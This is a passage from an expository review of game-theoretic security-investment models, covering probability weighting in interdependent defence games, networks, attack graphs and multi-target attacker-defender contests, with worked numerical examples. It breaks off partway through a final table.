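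If the players differ, a weighting player's small investment can prevent a larger one. Suppose one player has an α of 0.6, the others are unweighted, and protection costs £90. Any of the unweighted players would pay £90 to avoid a certain loss of £100. But if the weighting player invests her 0.205, the others each face an expected loss of £79.50, which is less than £90, so none of them will pay. This is an equilibrium with an attack probability of about 80 per cent. In another equilibrium, an unweighted player pays the £90 and everyone is safe, so the group is better off if the weighting player invests nothing.

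When protection is cheap, weighting can affect a best shot game in which the players have no way to agree on who pays. If protection costs £30, a player who does not weight probabilities is indifferent between paying and not paying when there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody else will pay. A player with an α of 0.6 is indifferent at 25.6 per cent, because she gives that risk a weight of 0.3. In a group of five, each player therefore pays slightly more often, and the attack probability falls from 22 to 18 per cent. This assumes that players weight the uncertainty about each other's choices as they weight any other risk.

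### Can a group end up with no protection at all?

Hota and Sundaram conclude in the network version of their paper that neither weakest link nor best shot games have a completely unprotected equilibrium under probability weighting. This is right for best shot, because when nobody else invests, any player can reduce the risk alone, and a player who weights probabilities will always invest something.

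For weakest link, the conclusion is a slip and contradicts the proposition the paper proves for that game. Under that proposition, any common investment from zero up to 1 − X is an equilibrium. A player who invests alone leaves the attack probability at 1 and loses her money, so she has no reason to start, however she weights probabilities. The paper's summary of results is correct because it makes the claim for best shot only.

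The unprotected group stays unprotected even though all its members would prefer to invest a little together. If full protection costs £90 and all players invest 0.01, each pays 90p and her weighted loss falls by about £6.10. They would all accept this even if full protection cost £200. Any doubt that the others will invest nothing also makes a small investment worthwhile. If a player facing a cost of £90 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all the others will invest fully, she will invest about 0.01. Both results rely on the steepest part of the weighting curve, close to certainty, where there is little evidence.

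### The three games compared

The last table gives the equilibrium attack probabilities for five players, with and without weighting. The best shot rows assume that only one player pays for protection. At a cost ratio of 0.3, weighting makes a difference only under total effort, where it leads players to buy a little protection that they otherwise would not. Weighting does the most harm at 0.9, where it rules out full protection under both weakest link and best shot.

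| Rule | Players | *b/L* = 0.3 | *b/L* = 0.7 | *b/L* = 0.9 | *b/L* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total effort | α = 0.6 | 0.930 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Weakest link | Unweighted | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link | α = 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.02, or 0.64 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Best shot | Unweighted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | α = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

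## Networks in which each defender depends on neighbours

In all the games so far, each player's spending counts for everyone in the group, but real organisations are more exposed to the suppliers and partners they connect to than to strangers. In the network version of their model, Hota and Sundaram give each player a set of direct neighbours. The three formulas still apply, but each player's attack probability now depends only on the average, lowest or highest investment among herself and her neighbours. A single group is the special case in which all players are neighbours.

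Breaches do not spread from player to player in this model, so a player two links away can affect a defender only by changing how much the neighbour between them spends.

### Total effort: each player has a target

A player whose neighbourhood contains *d* people faces the same problem as a player in a group of *d*. She therefore stops investing when her attack probability falls to X, the higher of the two probabilities at which the slope of the weighting curve equals *db/L*. This happens when the investments in her neighbourhood add up to her target, *d*(1 − X). Her best response is to invest the target minus whatever her neighbours invest, but never less than 0 or more than 1.

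The next table gives the targets for players with an α of 0.6 and a cost ratio of 0.45.

| People in the neighbourhood | *db/L* | X | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.795 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.913 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.953 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.971 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.994 | 0.059 |

A player with many neighbours wants a smaller total and has more people to supply it, so she tends to spend little herself.

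Hota and Sundaram prove that an equilibrium exists if every player either always invests fully, because *db/L* is no greater than α, or meets three conditions. As in a single group, the gap between V and X must be greater than 1/*d*. V must also be below 1/*d*, and *w*(1/*d*) below *b/L*, so that the player would drop out even if all her neighbours invested fully. Her best response then falls continuously as her neighbours invest more. The proof considers a function that takes a list of investments, one per player, and replaces each with that player's best response to the others. Because the best responses are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the function leaves at least one list unchanged, and that list is an equilibrium. If the conditions fail, a best response can jump from 0 to 1 and the proof no longer works, although the game may still have an equilibrium, such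 as one in which everyone invests fully.

In a single group that meets these conditions, every equilibrium has the same attack probability, but this is not true on a network. Take six players in a ring, with the same α and cost ratio, so that each has a neighbourhood of three and a target of 0.262. In one equilibrium, each player invests 0.087 and faces an attack probability of 0.913. In another, every second player invests 0.262 and the others invest nothing. The three who invest still face 0.913, but each of the others has two neighbours who invest and faces only 0.825.

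### Ten players, six of whom invest

Hota and Sundaram illustrate the model with ten players who have the α and cost ratio used in the table. Node 7, in the middle, has links to nodes 4, 5, 6 and 8. The other five nodes (1, 2, 3, 9 and 10) are leaves, each with only one neighbour, which is one of those four. The players took turns choosing their best responses until nobody wanted to change. Each leaf ended up investing 0.41, node 7 invested 0.14, and nodes 4, 5, 6 and 8 invested nothing.

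The targets explain this pattern. A leaf's neighbourhood contains two people, so she makes sure that she and her neighbour invest at least 0.41 between them. That neighbour has at least three people in her neighbourhood, including the leaf, so her target is at most 0.26. She and the leaf already exceed it together, so she invests nothing and the leaf supplies the whole 0.41. Node 7 has four neighbours who all invest nothing, so she supplies her whole target of 0.14. Each step follows from the one before, so this is the only equilibrium.

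The first two steps are examples of a general result. If everyone in one player's neighbourhood also belongs to another's, the player with the smaller neighbourhood invests at least as much. The number of neighbours alone does not determine who invests more, since node 7 has more neighbours than node 8 but still invests more. Node 8 can rely on its leaves, while node 7's neighbours all rely on someone else. This reversal never occurs among players who have the same costs and do not weight probabilities, because each considers only whether *db/L* is below 1.

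Without probability weighting, at a cost ratio of 0.45, the leaves would invest fully and everyone else would invest nothing. Weighting raises a leaf's attack probability from 0.5 to 0.795 and lowers node 7's from 1 to 0.971. Weighting also had opposite effects in small and large groups, but here both effects occur in one network. The example only just meets the conditions for the existence proof, because a leaf gives a 50 per cent risk a weight of 0.448, and if the cost ratio were below that, she would invest fully alongside a fully invested neighbour.

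### Why equal numbers of neighbours give the worst guarantee

In the ten-player example every target is below 1, so each player can reach hers alone. In equilibrium, no player's attack probability can then exceed her own X, so the average of the players' X values is an upper bound on the average attack probability. This bound depends only on how many neighbours each player has.

X rises with the size of the neighbourhood, but each additional person adds less. In the table of targets, the third person adds 0.118 and the fourth adds 0.040. Two players with neighbourhoods of two and four therefore have an average X of 0.874, compared with 0.913 for two players with neighbourhoods of three. With a fixed number of links, the ceiling is highest when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Such a network can also reach its ceiling, because every player investing 1 − X is an equilibrium, as in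 the ring of six.

The star, in which one central player is everyone else's only neighbour, is at the other extreme. Hota and Sundaram prove that it has the lowest ceiling of all connected networks with a given number of players. Their proof starts from any other network and removes links that are not needed to keep it connected, which shrinks neighbourhoods and lowers the ceiling. It then moves a leaf from another player to the best-connected one. This shrinks one neighbourhood and enlarges a bigger one. Because X rises ever more slowly as a neighbourhood grows, the first change lowers the sum by more than the second raises it. Repeating the move eventually produces a star.

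| Ten players arranged as | Links | Ceiling on average attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| A ring | 10 | 0.913 |
| A star, plus one link between two leaves | 10 | 0.839 |
| A line | 9 | 0.889 |
| A star | 9 | 0.815 |

The ceiling can overstate the risk. In a star network of ten defenders, each leaf invests 0.41 and the centre invests nothing, yet the centre's attack probability is 0.63, the lowest in the network, because nine neighbours protect it. The true average attack probability is 0.78. Players who do not weight probabilities gain even more from a star at this cost ratio. Their average attack probability is 0.46 in the star, where the leaves invest fully, and 1 in the ring, where nobody invests.

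However, the star is a poor model for laying out a real network. Hota and Sundaram attribute its advantage to the total effort rule, under which attackers do not choose their targets by position. An attacker who wanted to cut the network apart would attack the star's centre.

### Best shot: who pays in a network

Under best shot, a player has no reason to invest if a neighbour does, and otherwise does best to invest as a lone defender would. The players who invest must therefore form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours and every other player is next to at least one of them.

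Five people stand in a row, A – B – C – D – E, and each is a neighbour of the people beside her. In equilibrium, the payers can be B and D, since everyone else is next to one of them, or A, C and E. A and B cannot both pay, because either would save money by stopping. A and E cannot be the only payers, because C would have no paying neighbour and would start to pay.

The number of payers can vary widely between equilibria. In the ten-player example, the payers can be nodes 2, 3, 4 and 8, or nodes 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 and 10. If protection costs £45 and an attack costs £100, each payer invests fully and everyone is safe in both equilibria, but the total cost is £180 in the first and £270 in the second. The gap is wider in the star, where the centre can protect all ten players for £45, or the nine leaves can pay £405 between them while the centre pays nothing.

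As in a single group, weighting changes only how much each payer spends, and not which sets of payers are possible.

### Weakest link: only connectedness matters

Under weakest link, no player gains by investing more than her lowest-investing neighbour. In equilibrium, each player therefore invests no more than any of her neighbours. Because this is true of both players on every link, neighbours invest the same amount. If a path of links joins every pair of players, all players in the network must invest the same amount.

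A chain of a thousand firms therefore has the same equilibria as a thousand firms that are all each other's neighbours. If the network is in separate pieces, each piece can settle on its own level of investment. The player least inclined to invest sets the highest possible level for everyone connected to her, however many links away they are.

The shape of the network matters when players doubt each other. Suppose, as before, that each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of investing nothing and otherwise invests fully. In a chain, a player depends on at most two neighbours. If protection costs £30, she invests fully in a chain of any length, while an unweighted player in a single group stops doing so once the group has 121 members. Weighting removes much of this advantage when protection is expensive. At £70, an unweighted player in the chain still invests fully, but one with an α of 0.6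 and two neighbours cuts back, as she would in a group of three.

### Attack graphs: when the intruder moves through the network

Computer intruders often break into one poorly protected machine and use it to reach the next. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Impacts of Behavioral Probability Weighting on Security Investments in Interdependent Systems*. They use an attack graph, in which an arrow from one asset to another means that an intruder who controls the first can attack the second. The intruder starts outside and must succeed at every step of a route to reach a target. The defenders assume that the intruder will take the route most likely to succeed.

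Each defender has a fixed budget to divide among the steps. Investments here are measured in units and can exceed 1. If a step has *x* units of protection, the intruder gets past it with probability *e*^−*x*, which is 37 per cent for one unit and 14 per cent for two. The chance of getting through a route is the product of these probabilities, so it depends only on the total investment along the route. The model therefore combines the total effort rule, since investments add up along a route, with the weakest link rule, since the least protected route decides the outcome.

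The main example can be pictured as a building where an intruder has to get through an outer gate, then one of two corridors with two doors each, and finally a vault door. Money spent on the gate or the vault protects against both routes, but money spent on one corridor does nothing if the intruder takes the other. A defender who takes probabilities at their true value therefore puts her whole budget on the gate, the vault or both. In general, she should spend only on a minimum cut, a smallest set of steps that includes at least one from every route. If that set has *N* steps, the network also contains *N* routes that share no steps, so a budget of *B* must leave at least one of those routes with *B/N* or less. Spending *B/N* on each step of the cut gives every route at least that much, which is the most any plan can guarantee.

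A defender who weights probabilities in this model applies Prelec's curve to each step and then multiplies the results. With this formula for protection, a step with *x* units has a weight of exp(−*x*^α), so an α of 0.5 replaces *x* with its square root. The table shows her best plan with a budget of six units.

| | Unweighted | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 3 | 2 |
| Each of the four corridor doors | 0 | 0.5 |
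| Vault | 3 | 2 |
| Total along the intruder's route | 6 | 5 |
| True chance of losing the vault | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Chance as the weighting defender sees it | 3.1% | 1.4% |

The weighting defender puts two units on the corridors, but the intruder meets only one of those units, so her plan makes the vault 2.7 times as likely to fall. By her own reckoning, it halves the risk. Half a unit on any door multiplies the intruder's true chance of passing it by 0.61. She perceives that chance as falling from 100 to 49 per cent on an unprotected door, where the weighting curve is steep, but only from 24 to 21 per cent on a door that already has two units.

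(Anyone checking the example against the papers should add up the investments directly. The formula they print for the weighting defender's loss implies a total of 4.5 units along the route, but the investments they derive add up to 5.)

The share of the budget that she wastes in this building depends on α.

| α | Share of budget wasted | Increase in true risk with six units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3% | 1.2 times |
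| 0.6 | 13% | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 19% | 3.2 times |

The distortion, however strong, never wastes more than a quarter of the budget, but risk rises exponentially with the amount wasted. With 12 units and an α of 0.5, the vault would be 7.4 times as likely to fall as it would be without the distortion, although both probabilities would be tiny.

### When a weighting defender protects someone else

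One defender's misallocated investment can still help another. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* gives an example with two defenders. Two separate paths of two steps each lead to the first defender's asset, and one more step leads from there to the second's. Each asset is worth 200. The first defender has a budget of 5 units and the second has 20.

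If neither defender weights probabilities, the first puts 1.25 units on each of her four steps, and the second puts all 20 on the last step, which every route to her asset has to cross. The first defender's asset falls with probability *e*^−2.5, or 8 per cent, and the total expected loss is 16.42. If the second defender weights probabilities with an α of 0.6, she moves 1.34 units to each of the four earlier steps and leaves 14.64 on the last. The first defender's asset then has 5.18 units protecting it on either path, and the total expected loss falls to 1.13. The second defender's own asset becomes about 15 times as likely to fall, but the probability rises only from about one in 6 billion to one in 400 million.

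In the 2019 paper, Abdallah and colleagues found the same effect in a slightly different network, where the total loss fell from 18.14 to 0.36. Both examples are favourable cases for weighting, because the weighting defender is four times as rich as her neighbour and needs to protect the same route. An unweighted defender could move the same money with almost no harm to herself, but has no reason to. As in the large total effort groups, the weighting mistake does some good by making a player spend where others benefit.

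It does not do so reliably. The 2020 paper also describes a game with two equilibria between two defenders who both have an α of 0.5. Their combined expected loss is almost six times as large in one equilibrium as in the other, and each equilibrium leaves a different defender better off.

That paper also shows that the Price of Behavioral Anarchy, the ratio of the true cost of the worst equilibrium to that of the planner's solution, never exceeds *e*^*B*, where *B* is the combined budget. In a long enough chain of defenders, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Almost all the value lies in the first asset, so the planner would put the whole budget on the first step, but each defender spends her small share on the step leading into her own asset. Defenders who do not weight probabilities could end up in the same equilibrium, so the bound reflects selfish spending more than misjudged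 risk.

### How large are the losses?

Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, estimated the effect on two more realistic systems, each with two defenders. One is part of an electricity network, where an intruder tries to take over a solar generator or an electric vehicle charging station. The other is an industrial control system that operates valves. They took the starting probabilities for the steps from the scores of known software vulnerabilities. Compared with the losses predicted by a method that assumes defenders spend only on the critical steps, losses with weighting defenders were up to 3.34 times as high in the electricity network and up to 3.57 times as high in the control system.

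These losses are simulated and depend on the assumed α and the formula for protection, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the totals. Raising the number of links between the two halves of the electricity network from 2 to 12 increased the loss sixfold for defenders who did not weight probabilities and about thirteenfold for defenders with an α of 0.6. With each new link, a weighting defender has another step on which to waste money. In the control system, giving each defender 18 remote units to protect instead of 3, on the same budget, raised losses by 344 per cent without weighting and by 882 per cent with an α of 0.4.

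Cooperation made up for much of the damage. In one test, one defender had only a fifth of the total budget, and each could spend only on her own part of the electricity network. Letting both spend anywhere cut the total loss by 88.5 per cent for defenders who did not weight probabilities and by 81.2 per cent for defenders with an α of 0.6. When the budgets were split 40 to 60 or more unequally, two defenders who weighted probabilities but could spend anywhere lost less than two who did not weight them but could spend only on their own parts. In those systems, letting organisations spend on each other's networks may help more than training them to judge risk correctly.

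The two 2020 papers seem to give conflicting results about budgets. In one, the inefficiency in the electricity network grows with the budget, while *BASCPS* describes the harm as worst at moderate budgets. The building example suggests how both could be true. With an α of 0.5, the ratio between the two risks grows without limit as the budget rises, but the difference between them peaks at 7 percentage points, at a budget of about 1.1 units, and then shrinks towards zero. A defender who cares about the money she expects to lose should worry most about moderate budgets.

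### Do people weight each step or the whole route?

The results in the building example depend on the defender weighting each step separately. If she instead calculated the intruder's chance of completing the whole route and weighted that single number, she would put all her money on the gate and the vault, as an unweighted defender does, whatever her α. The weighting curve always rises with the true probability, so the plan with the lowest true risk also has the lowest weighted risk. Weighting could still affect how she divides money between targets, but not how she protects a single target.

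The two methods can distort a risk in opposite directions. If an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of two doors, the true chance of passing both is 25 per cent. With an α of 0.5, a defender who weights the chance for each door puts it at 19 per cent, and one who weights the combined chance puts it at 31 per cent. For any route with more than one uncertain step, weighting each step makes the attack look less likely than weighting the combined chance.

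Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper contains a related test. Participants imagined a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending with nothing. They had to decide in advance what they would take if they got past this stage, either a sure 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and most chose the sure amount. When other participants saw the same prospects as overall chances, 25 per cent for 3,000 and 20 per cent for 4,000, most chose the 4,000. Someone who weights the overall probabilities would choose the same way in both versions. The majority's answers fit weighting each stage separately, because the first stage is then common to both options and the choice is between a certainty and an 80 per cent chance.

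That result supports weighting by step when people see the steps. It also suggests that whether people weight each step or the overall risk depends on how the risk is presented. A security team working through a list of individually scored vulnerabilities is likely to weight them one at a time, while a manager who sees only the overall chance of losing a database can weight only that number. If so, reporting the overall risk of each plan would correct the misplaced spending without changing anyone's α.

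Evidence from defenders is indirect. In an experiment for *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues asked 145 students to protect a network much like the building, and only 27 per cent of their decisions matched the unweighted plan of putting everything on the critical step. Weighting the whole route leads to the same plan, so it can't explain the other decisions. Weighting each step may not explain them either, because in a second network most students also put money on a link where both methods of weighting recommend nothing. This suggests that many people like to spread their money around.

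## One attacker against several targets

So far the attacker has been a fixed threat, such as a storm or an intruder who takes the easiest route without using any resources. An attacker who has to use resources must decide where to attack and how hard, and the defender has to anticipate both decisions.

### Varian's duel

Varian ends his paper with a model of one defender and one attacker, in which the probability that the system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. He compares their cost-benefit ratios, meaning each player's cost per unit of effort divided by the value of success to that player. Varian concludes that if the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to deter him. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender makes as much effort as she can and the attacker makes just enough to keep her at that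 level.

We can test this with Ann from the earlier example. She values a working system at £90 and pays £10 for a unit of effort. The curve is the same as before, except that *E* is now her effort minus a burglar's, and the system always fails if his effort matches hers. A failure is worth £90 to him. With no burglar, Ann supplies two units and the system works two thirds of the time.

If effort costs the burglar £40 a unit, he gives up, as Varian predicts. Matching Ann's two units would leave him with £10, while he expects £30 from doing nothing, because the system fails a third of the time anyway. If effort costs him £20 a unit, he can match her for £40 and keep £50, so he does better by matching her, although his ratio is still twice Ann's and he should give up by Varian's rule. Ann would then raise her effort to four units, the burglar would give up, Ann would cut back to two, and he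 would return, so no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium.

This happens because Ann's returns diminish, which gives the burglar increasing returns. Each unit he adds does more damage than the one before, so he does best either to spend nothing or to spend enough to win outright. Varian's all-out solution puts him where one more unit would bring in exactly what it costs, which on this curve is where his payoff is lowest. If effort costs him £5 a unit and Ann can supply at most five units, he makes about £12 there, compared with £15 from doing nothing and £65 from matching her. Comparing the ratios gives a fair idea of who has the advantage, but when the attacker chooses his effort, players often have to randomise.

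### An attacker who needs only one breach

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold all of several fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. Each player's chance of winning a front is that player's share of the money spent there, so a defender who spends £6 against an attacker's £2 holds the front 75 per cent of the time.

Suppose success is worth £100 to either player. With one front, each player spends £25, and the defender holds it half the time and comes out £25 ahead on average. With two fronts, each player spends £12.50 per front. The defender holds both a quarter of the time, which just covers her costs. With more than two, she would lose money by fighting every time, so she sometimes surrenders without spending anything. With four fronts, she fights one time in three and spends about £7.90 on each front, while the attacker always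 spends about £2.60 on each. When she fights, she holds each front with probability 0.75 and all four with probability 0.32. Overall, she holds all four about 10.5 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average. Clark and Konrad find that with many fronts her payoff is still zero even if she has an advantage on each.

The attacker covers every front because the first pound he spends on a front raises his chance there more than any later pound does.

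### One random target, or all of them

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume that whoever spends more on a target wins it for certain, and that the defender wins ties. The attacker therefore picks one target at random and attacks only that one.

With four targets and £100 at stake for each player, the defender leaves every target unprotected three quarters of the time. Otherwise she draws a random amount between £0 and £25 and spends that amount on each target. The attacker spends a random amount between £0 and £25 on one target. The defender keeps the system only when she protects it and draws the higher amount, which happens one time in eight. On average, she breaks even and the attacker gains £75.

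Spending the same amount on defending every target makes a second attack pointless. The attacker needs only one success, and if his largest attack fails, a smaller one elsewhere will fail too. This costs the defender nothing extra, because four matching random amounts cost the same on average as four drawn separately.

A defender with enough at stake can also deter attacks. If the system were worth £800 to her and £100 to the attacker, he would stay away half the time. In general, he sometimes stays away when her stake is more than his multiplied by the number of targets.

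If the attacker has to destroy all four targets, the roles are reversed. With £100 at stake for each player, he does not attack three quarters of the time, and otherwise spends the same random amount on each of the four. The defender protects one target, chosen at random, and the system survives seven times in eight.

Kovenock and Roberson's solution also covers systems that mix essential parts and spares. An essential part adds 1 to the defender's exposure, and a group of *n* interchangeable parts adds 1/*n*. A system with two essential parts has an exposure of 2, and with equal stakes it survives a quarter of the time. If one part gets a spare, the exposure falls to 1.5 and the system survives a third of the time. The attacker then attacks the part without a spare two times in three. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, find the same pattern when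 the attacker wants to disconnect a network. He attacks one randomly chosen set of nodes that is just large enough to do so.

In a later version of the first paper, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) attribute the contrast with Clark and Konrad to the role of luck. Both models use the same formula, in which an attacker who spends *a* against a defender's *d* wins with probability *a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *d*^*m*). A player who spends twice as much as the other wins 67 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, as in Clark and Konrad's model, 94 per cent of the time if *m* is 4, and always if *m* is infinite. For a single target, every value above 2 gives the same average payoffs as an infinite one, so the model without luck is less extreme than it looks. The defender should expect probes of every target when luck matters a great deal, and one concentrated attack when it matters little.

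Both models assume that the attacker moves without seeing the defence. This assumption suits random patrols and hidden safeguards better than it suits a wall that anyone can inspect.

### Equal budgets and four targets

Players in Kovenock and Roberson's model can spend as much as they like and keep what they save. Many real defenders instead have a fixed budget to use up. The standard model of this situation is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Émile Borel described the game in 1921, and its name comes from a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force. The General Lotto game is an easier version in which players only have to stay within their budgets on average.

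*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the solution for a defender with a budget of *X* who must hold all *n* targets against an attacker with a budget of *Y*. She holds them with probability

*X* / (2*nY*) if *X* is less than *nY*, and 1 − *nY* / (2*X*) otherwise.

The defender would achieve the same result with a single target against an attacker with *n* times the budget. With four targets and equal budgets, the formula gives 1/8.

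The players' strategies are enough to check that figure by hand. Suppose each player has ten units. One time in four, the defender puts the same random amount, between 0 and 20 units, on every target, and otherwise she spends nothing, so she spends ten units on average. The attacker always puts a random amount between 0 and 20 on one target, which also averages ten. When the defender does spend, she has the higher amount half the time, so she holds all four targets one time in eight.

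Neither player can do better. Each unit the attacker adds to his chosen target, up to 20, raises his chance of success by 1.25 percentage points, so only his average spending matters. The same holds for each unit the defender puts on any target. But her strategy sometimes requires 80 units at once, so a defender limited to ten units a day could not use it.

The next table shows how quickly extra targets hurt a defender who is otherwise the attacker's equal.

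| Targets | Chance of holding all, winning by share of spending | Chance of holding all, higher spending wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 5% |

The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance of holding ten targets, and twenty times the attacker's budget for a three-in-four chance.

### Defences that work against more than one kind of attack

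Organisations face different kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, and have different tools against each. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) model a defender with some tools that work against several kinds of attack. The attacker has a separate budget for each kind and needs only one attack to succeed.

The defender's chance depends on *S*, the sum of each attack budget divided by the effective defence against it. If *S* is more than 1, she holds with probability 1/(2*S*). She does best to divide her flexible tools so that *S* is as small as possible. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that this is exact for two kinds of attack. For five, they could only calculate upper and lower limits on her chance, which agreed to within 0.00000003.

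In this setting, the attacker has a budget of 3 for one kind of attack and 1 for another. Suppose the defender has 1 unit of a tool that works only against the better-funded attack and 3 units of a second tool. If the second tool works only against the other attack, *S* is 3/1 + 1/3, or 3.33, and she holds 15 per cent of the time. If it also works against the better-funded attack at 80 per cent effectiveness, she uses about half of it against that attack, and her chance rises to 25 per cent. The gain is this large because her budgets were badly matched to the threats.

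### Why a weighting defender guards her best asset too heavily

Probability weighting would not change the budget games above if each player weighted the overall chance of a breach. The reason is the same as for a defender protecting a single target in an attack graph. Weighting matters when targets have different values.

Abdallah, Cason and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Behavioral Probability Weighting in a Simultaneous Multi-Target Attacker-Defender Game*, study a defender and an attacker who divide fixed budgets among several assets, each of which can fall separately. If the defender puts *x* units on an asset and the attacker puts *y* units there, the attack succeeds with probability

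*p* = *e*^(−*x*−*a*) (1 − *e*^(−*y*))

where *a* is the protection the asset already has. Both sides face diminishing returns, so they can settle on fixed amounts. Abdallah and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if both players rank the assets in the same order and every attack's chance of success stays below 1/*e*. Above that probability, a weighting attacker could face increasing returns, like the burglar in Varian's duel.

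In their main example, both players have ten units, *a* is 1, and the assets are worth 1,000, 200, 40 and 8 to both. An unweighted defender divides her budget so that each asset has the same expected loss, and an unweighted attacker then spreads his budget evenly. The table compares this with the equilibrium when the defender's α is 0.6 and the attacker is still unweighted.

| Asset's value | Defence, unweighted | Defence, α = 0.6 | Attack, unweighted defender | Attack, defender with α = 0.6 | True loss, unweighted | True loss, α = 0.6 |
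|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.91 | 6.77 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.48 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 3.30 | 2.97 | 2.50 | 2.84 | 2.48 | 3.56 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 0.26 | 2.50 | 3.94 | 2.48 | 11.16 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.72 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.92 | 17.64 |

An extra unit of defence lowers *p* at a rate of *p* itself, so a defender who takes probabilities at face value sees a benefit of *Lp* per unit. For a weighting defender, the slope of Prelec's curve turns this into

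*L* α (−ln *p*)^(α−1) *w*(*p*)

At the unweighted plan, every asset has an *Lp* of 2.48. With an α of 0.6, one more unit of spending instead seems worth 15.6 on the most valuable asset, 5.8 on the second, 2.5 on the third and 1.5 on the last. The most valuable asset is already the best protected, with a remaining risk of about 0.25 per cent, but the defender treats that as 5.3 per cent and keeps spending to reduce it. The less valuable assets have larger risks, which she exaggerates much less.

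The attacker responds by spending almost nothing on the best asset and concentrating on the third, but the defender causes most of the damage herself. Her true loss would still have been 17.0 if the attacker had kept spreading his budget evenly.

Abdallah and colleagues report that the total loss rises from 26.96 to 100.12 as the defender's α falls from 1 to 0.2. The formula they state gives lower totals, about 9.9 and 22.5, so weighting roughly doubles the loss instead of almost quadrupling it. (Their 26.96 is the figure without the existing protection.)

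The results also depend on how the attacker values the assets. If he values them all equally and does not weight probabilities, he spends more on attacking those the defender values least, because she protects them least.

### Who gains when both sides distort risk?

Abdallah and colleagues simulate only an attacker who does not weight probabilities, although their model allows him to. The next table gives the defender's true expected loss in the same example when one or both players have an α of 0.6.

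| | Unweighted attacker | Attacker with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted defender | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Defender with α = 0.6 | 17.6 | 19.4 |

An attacker who weights probabilities gives too much weight to his small chance of winning the most valuable asset, so he wastes effort on it even though it is the best defended. This slightly helps a defender who does not weight probabilities. It hurts a defender who does, because his attacks on that asset draw even more of her budget there and leave the third asset almost undefended. The attacker then gains from his own weighting, but only because it worsens her allocation.

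Weighting can also distort a player's view of what the opponent will do. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) models a contest between a chip manufacturer's hackers, who hide malicious circuits in a chip, and an agency that tests for them. Each side applies a weighting curve to the other's probabilities.

Suppose an attacker can tamper with part A of a chip, which would cost the defender £100, or part B, which would cost her £50, and he gains whatever she loses. She can test only one part and always catches tampering there. Without weighting, he chooses A a third of the time, she tests A two thirds of the time, and she expects to lose £33.33. If only the defender weights probabilities, with an α of 0.6, the attacker chooses A about 26.5 per cent of the time, because she overweights that chance and would always test A if he still chose it a third of the time. She still tests A two thirds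 of the time, since that keeps him indifferent between the parts, and her expected loss doesn't change. Her expected loss is also unchanged if only the attacker weights probabilities, but it rises to about £34 if both do. Weighting barely raises her expected loss in this game because each player's distortion changes only the other's behaviour.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-attitude-based defense strategy considering proactive strike, preventive strike and imperfect false targets*, use cumulative prospect theory, which applies decision weights to outcomes ranked from best to worst. The defender protects a single object and can also build decoys or strike the attacker's base first. The attacker sees her choices and then divides his budget between protecting his base, building decoys and attacking. In simulations, both sides do worse when both become more risk averse and better when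 both become more risk seeking. In the risk-seeking case, they do better because the defender strikes more and the attacker concentrates on protecting his base. As both become more loss averse, the attacker's outcome worsens quickly while the defender's barely changes.

These results show little about distorted probabilities, because Wu and colleagues keep the weighting curves fixed and vary only how the players value gains and losses. They also measure welfare with the same value function they vary. A gain of 20 counts as 11.0 when the exponent is 0.8 and 14.8 when it is 0.9, so a player can seem better off even when the outcome is the same. The paper is also inconsistent, since its introduction links a risk-seeking defender to the outcome in which both sides lose.

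### Noisy choices instead of distorted probabilities

A defender who weights probabilities misjudges them in the same way every time. A quantal-response player judges probabilities correctly and chooses better options more often than worse ones, but does not always choose the best one.

Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply this to a defender who divides a budget between two sites. The attacker sees the division and attacks the site where the expected loss is greater. The defender chooses each division with a probability proportional to exp(−λ × expected loss). If λ is zero, she chooses blindly, and as λ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best division. (The formula they print for the attacker has the wrong sign and would make him prefer the worse target, but their results vary only the defender's noise.)

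Suppose one site is worth £100 and the other £500, each unit of protection cuts the chance of a successful attack by 63 per cent, and the defender has ten units to place in whole numbers. If λ is 1 per pound, she chooses a division that costs her £1 more than another about 37 per cent as often as the cheaper one.

| Defender | Units on the £100 site and the £500 site | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
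| Unweighted, no noise | 4 and 6 | £1.83 |
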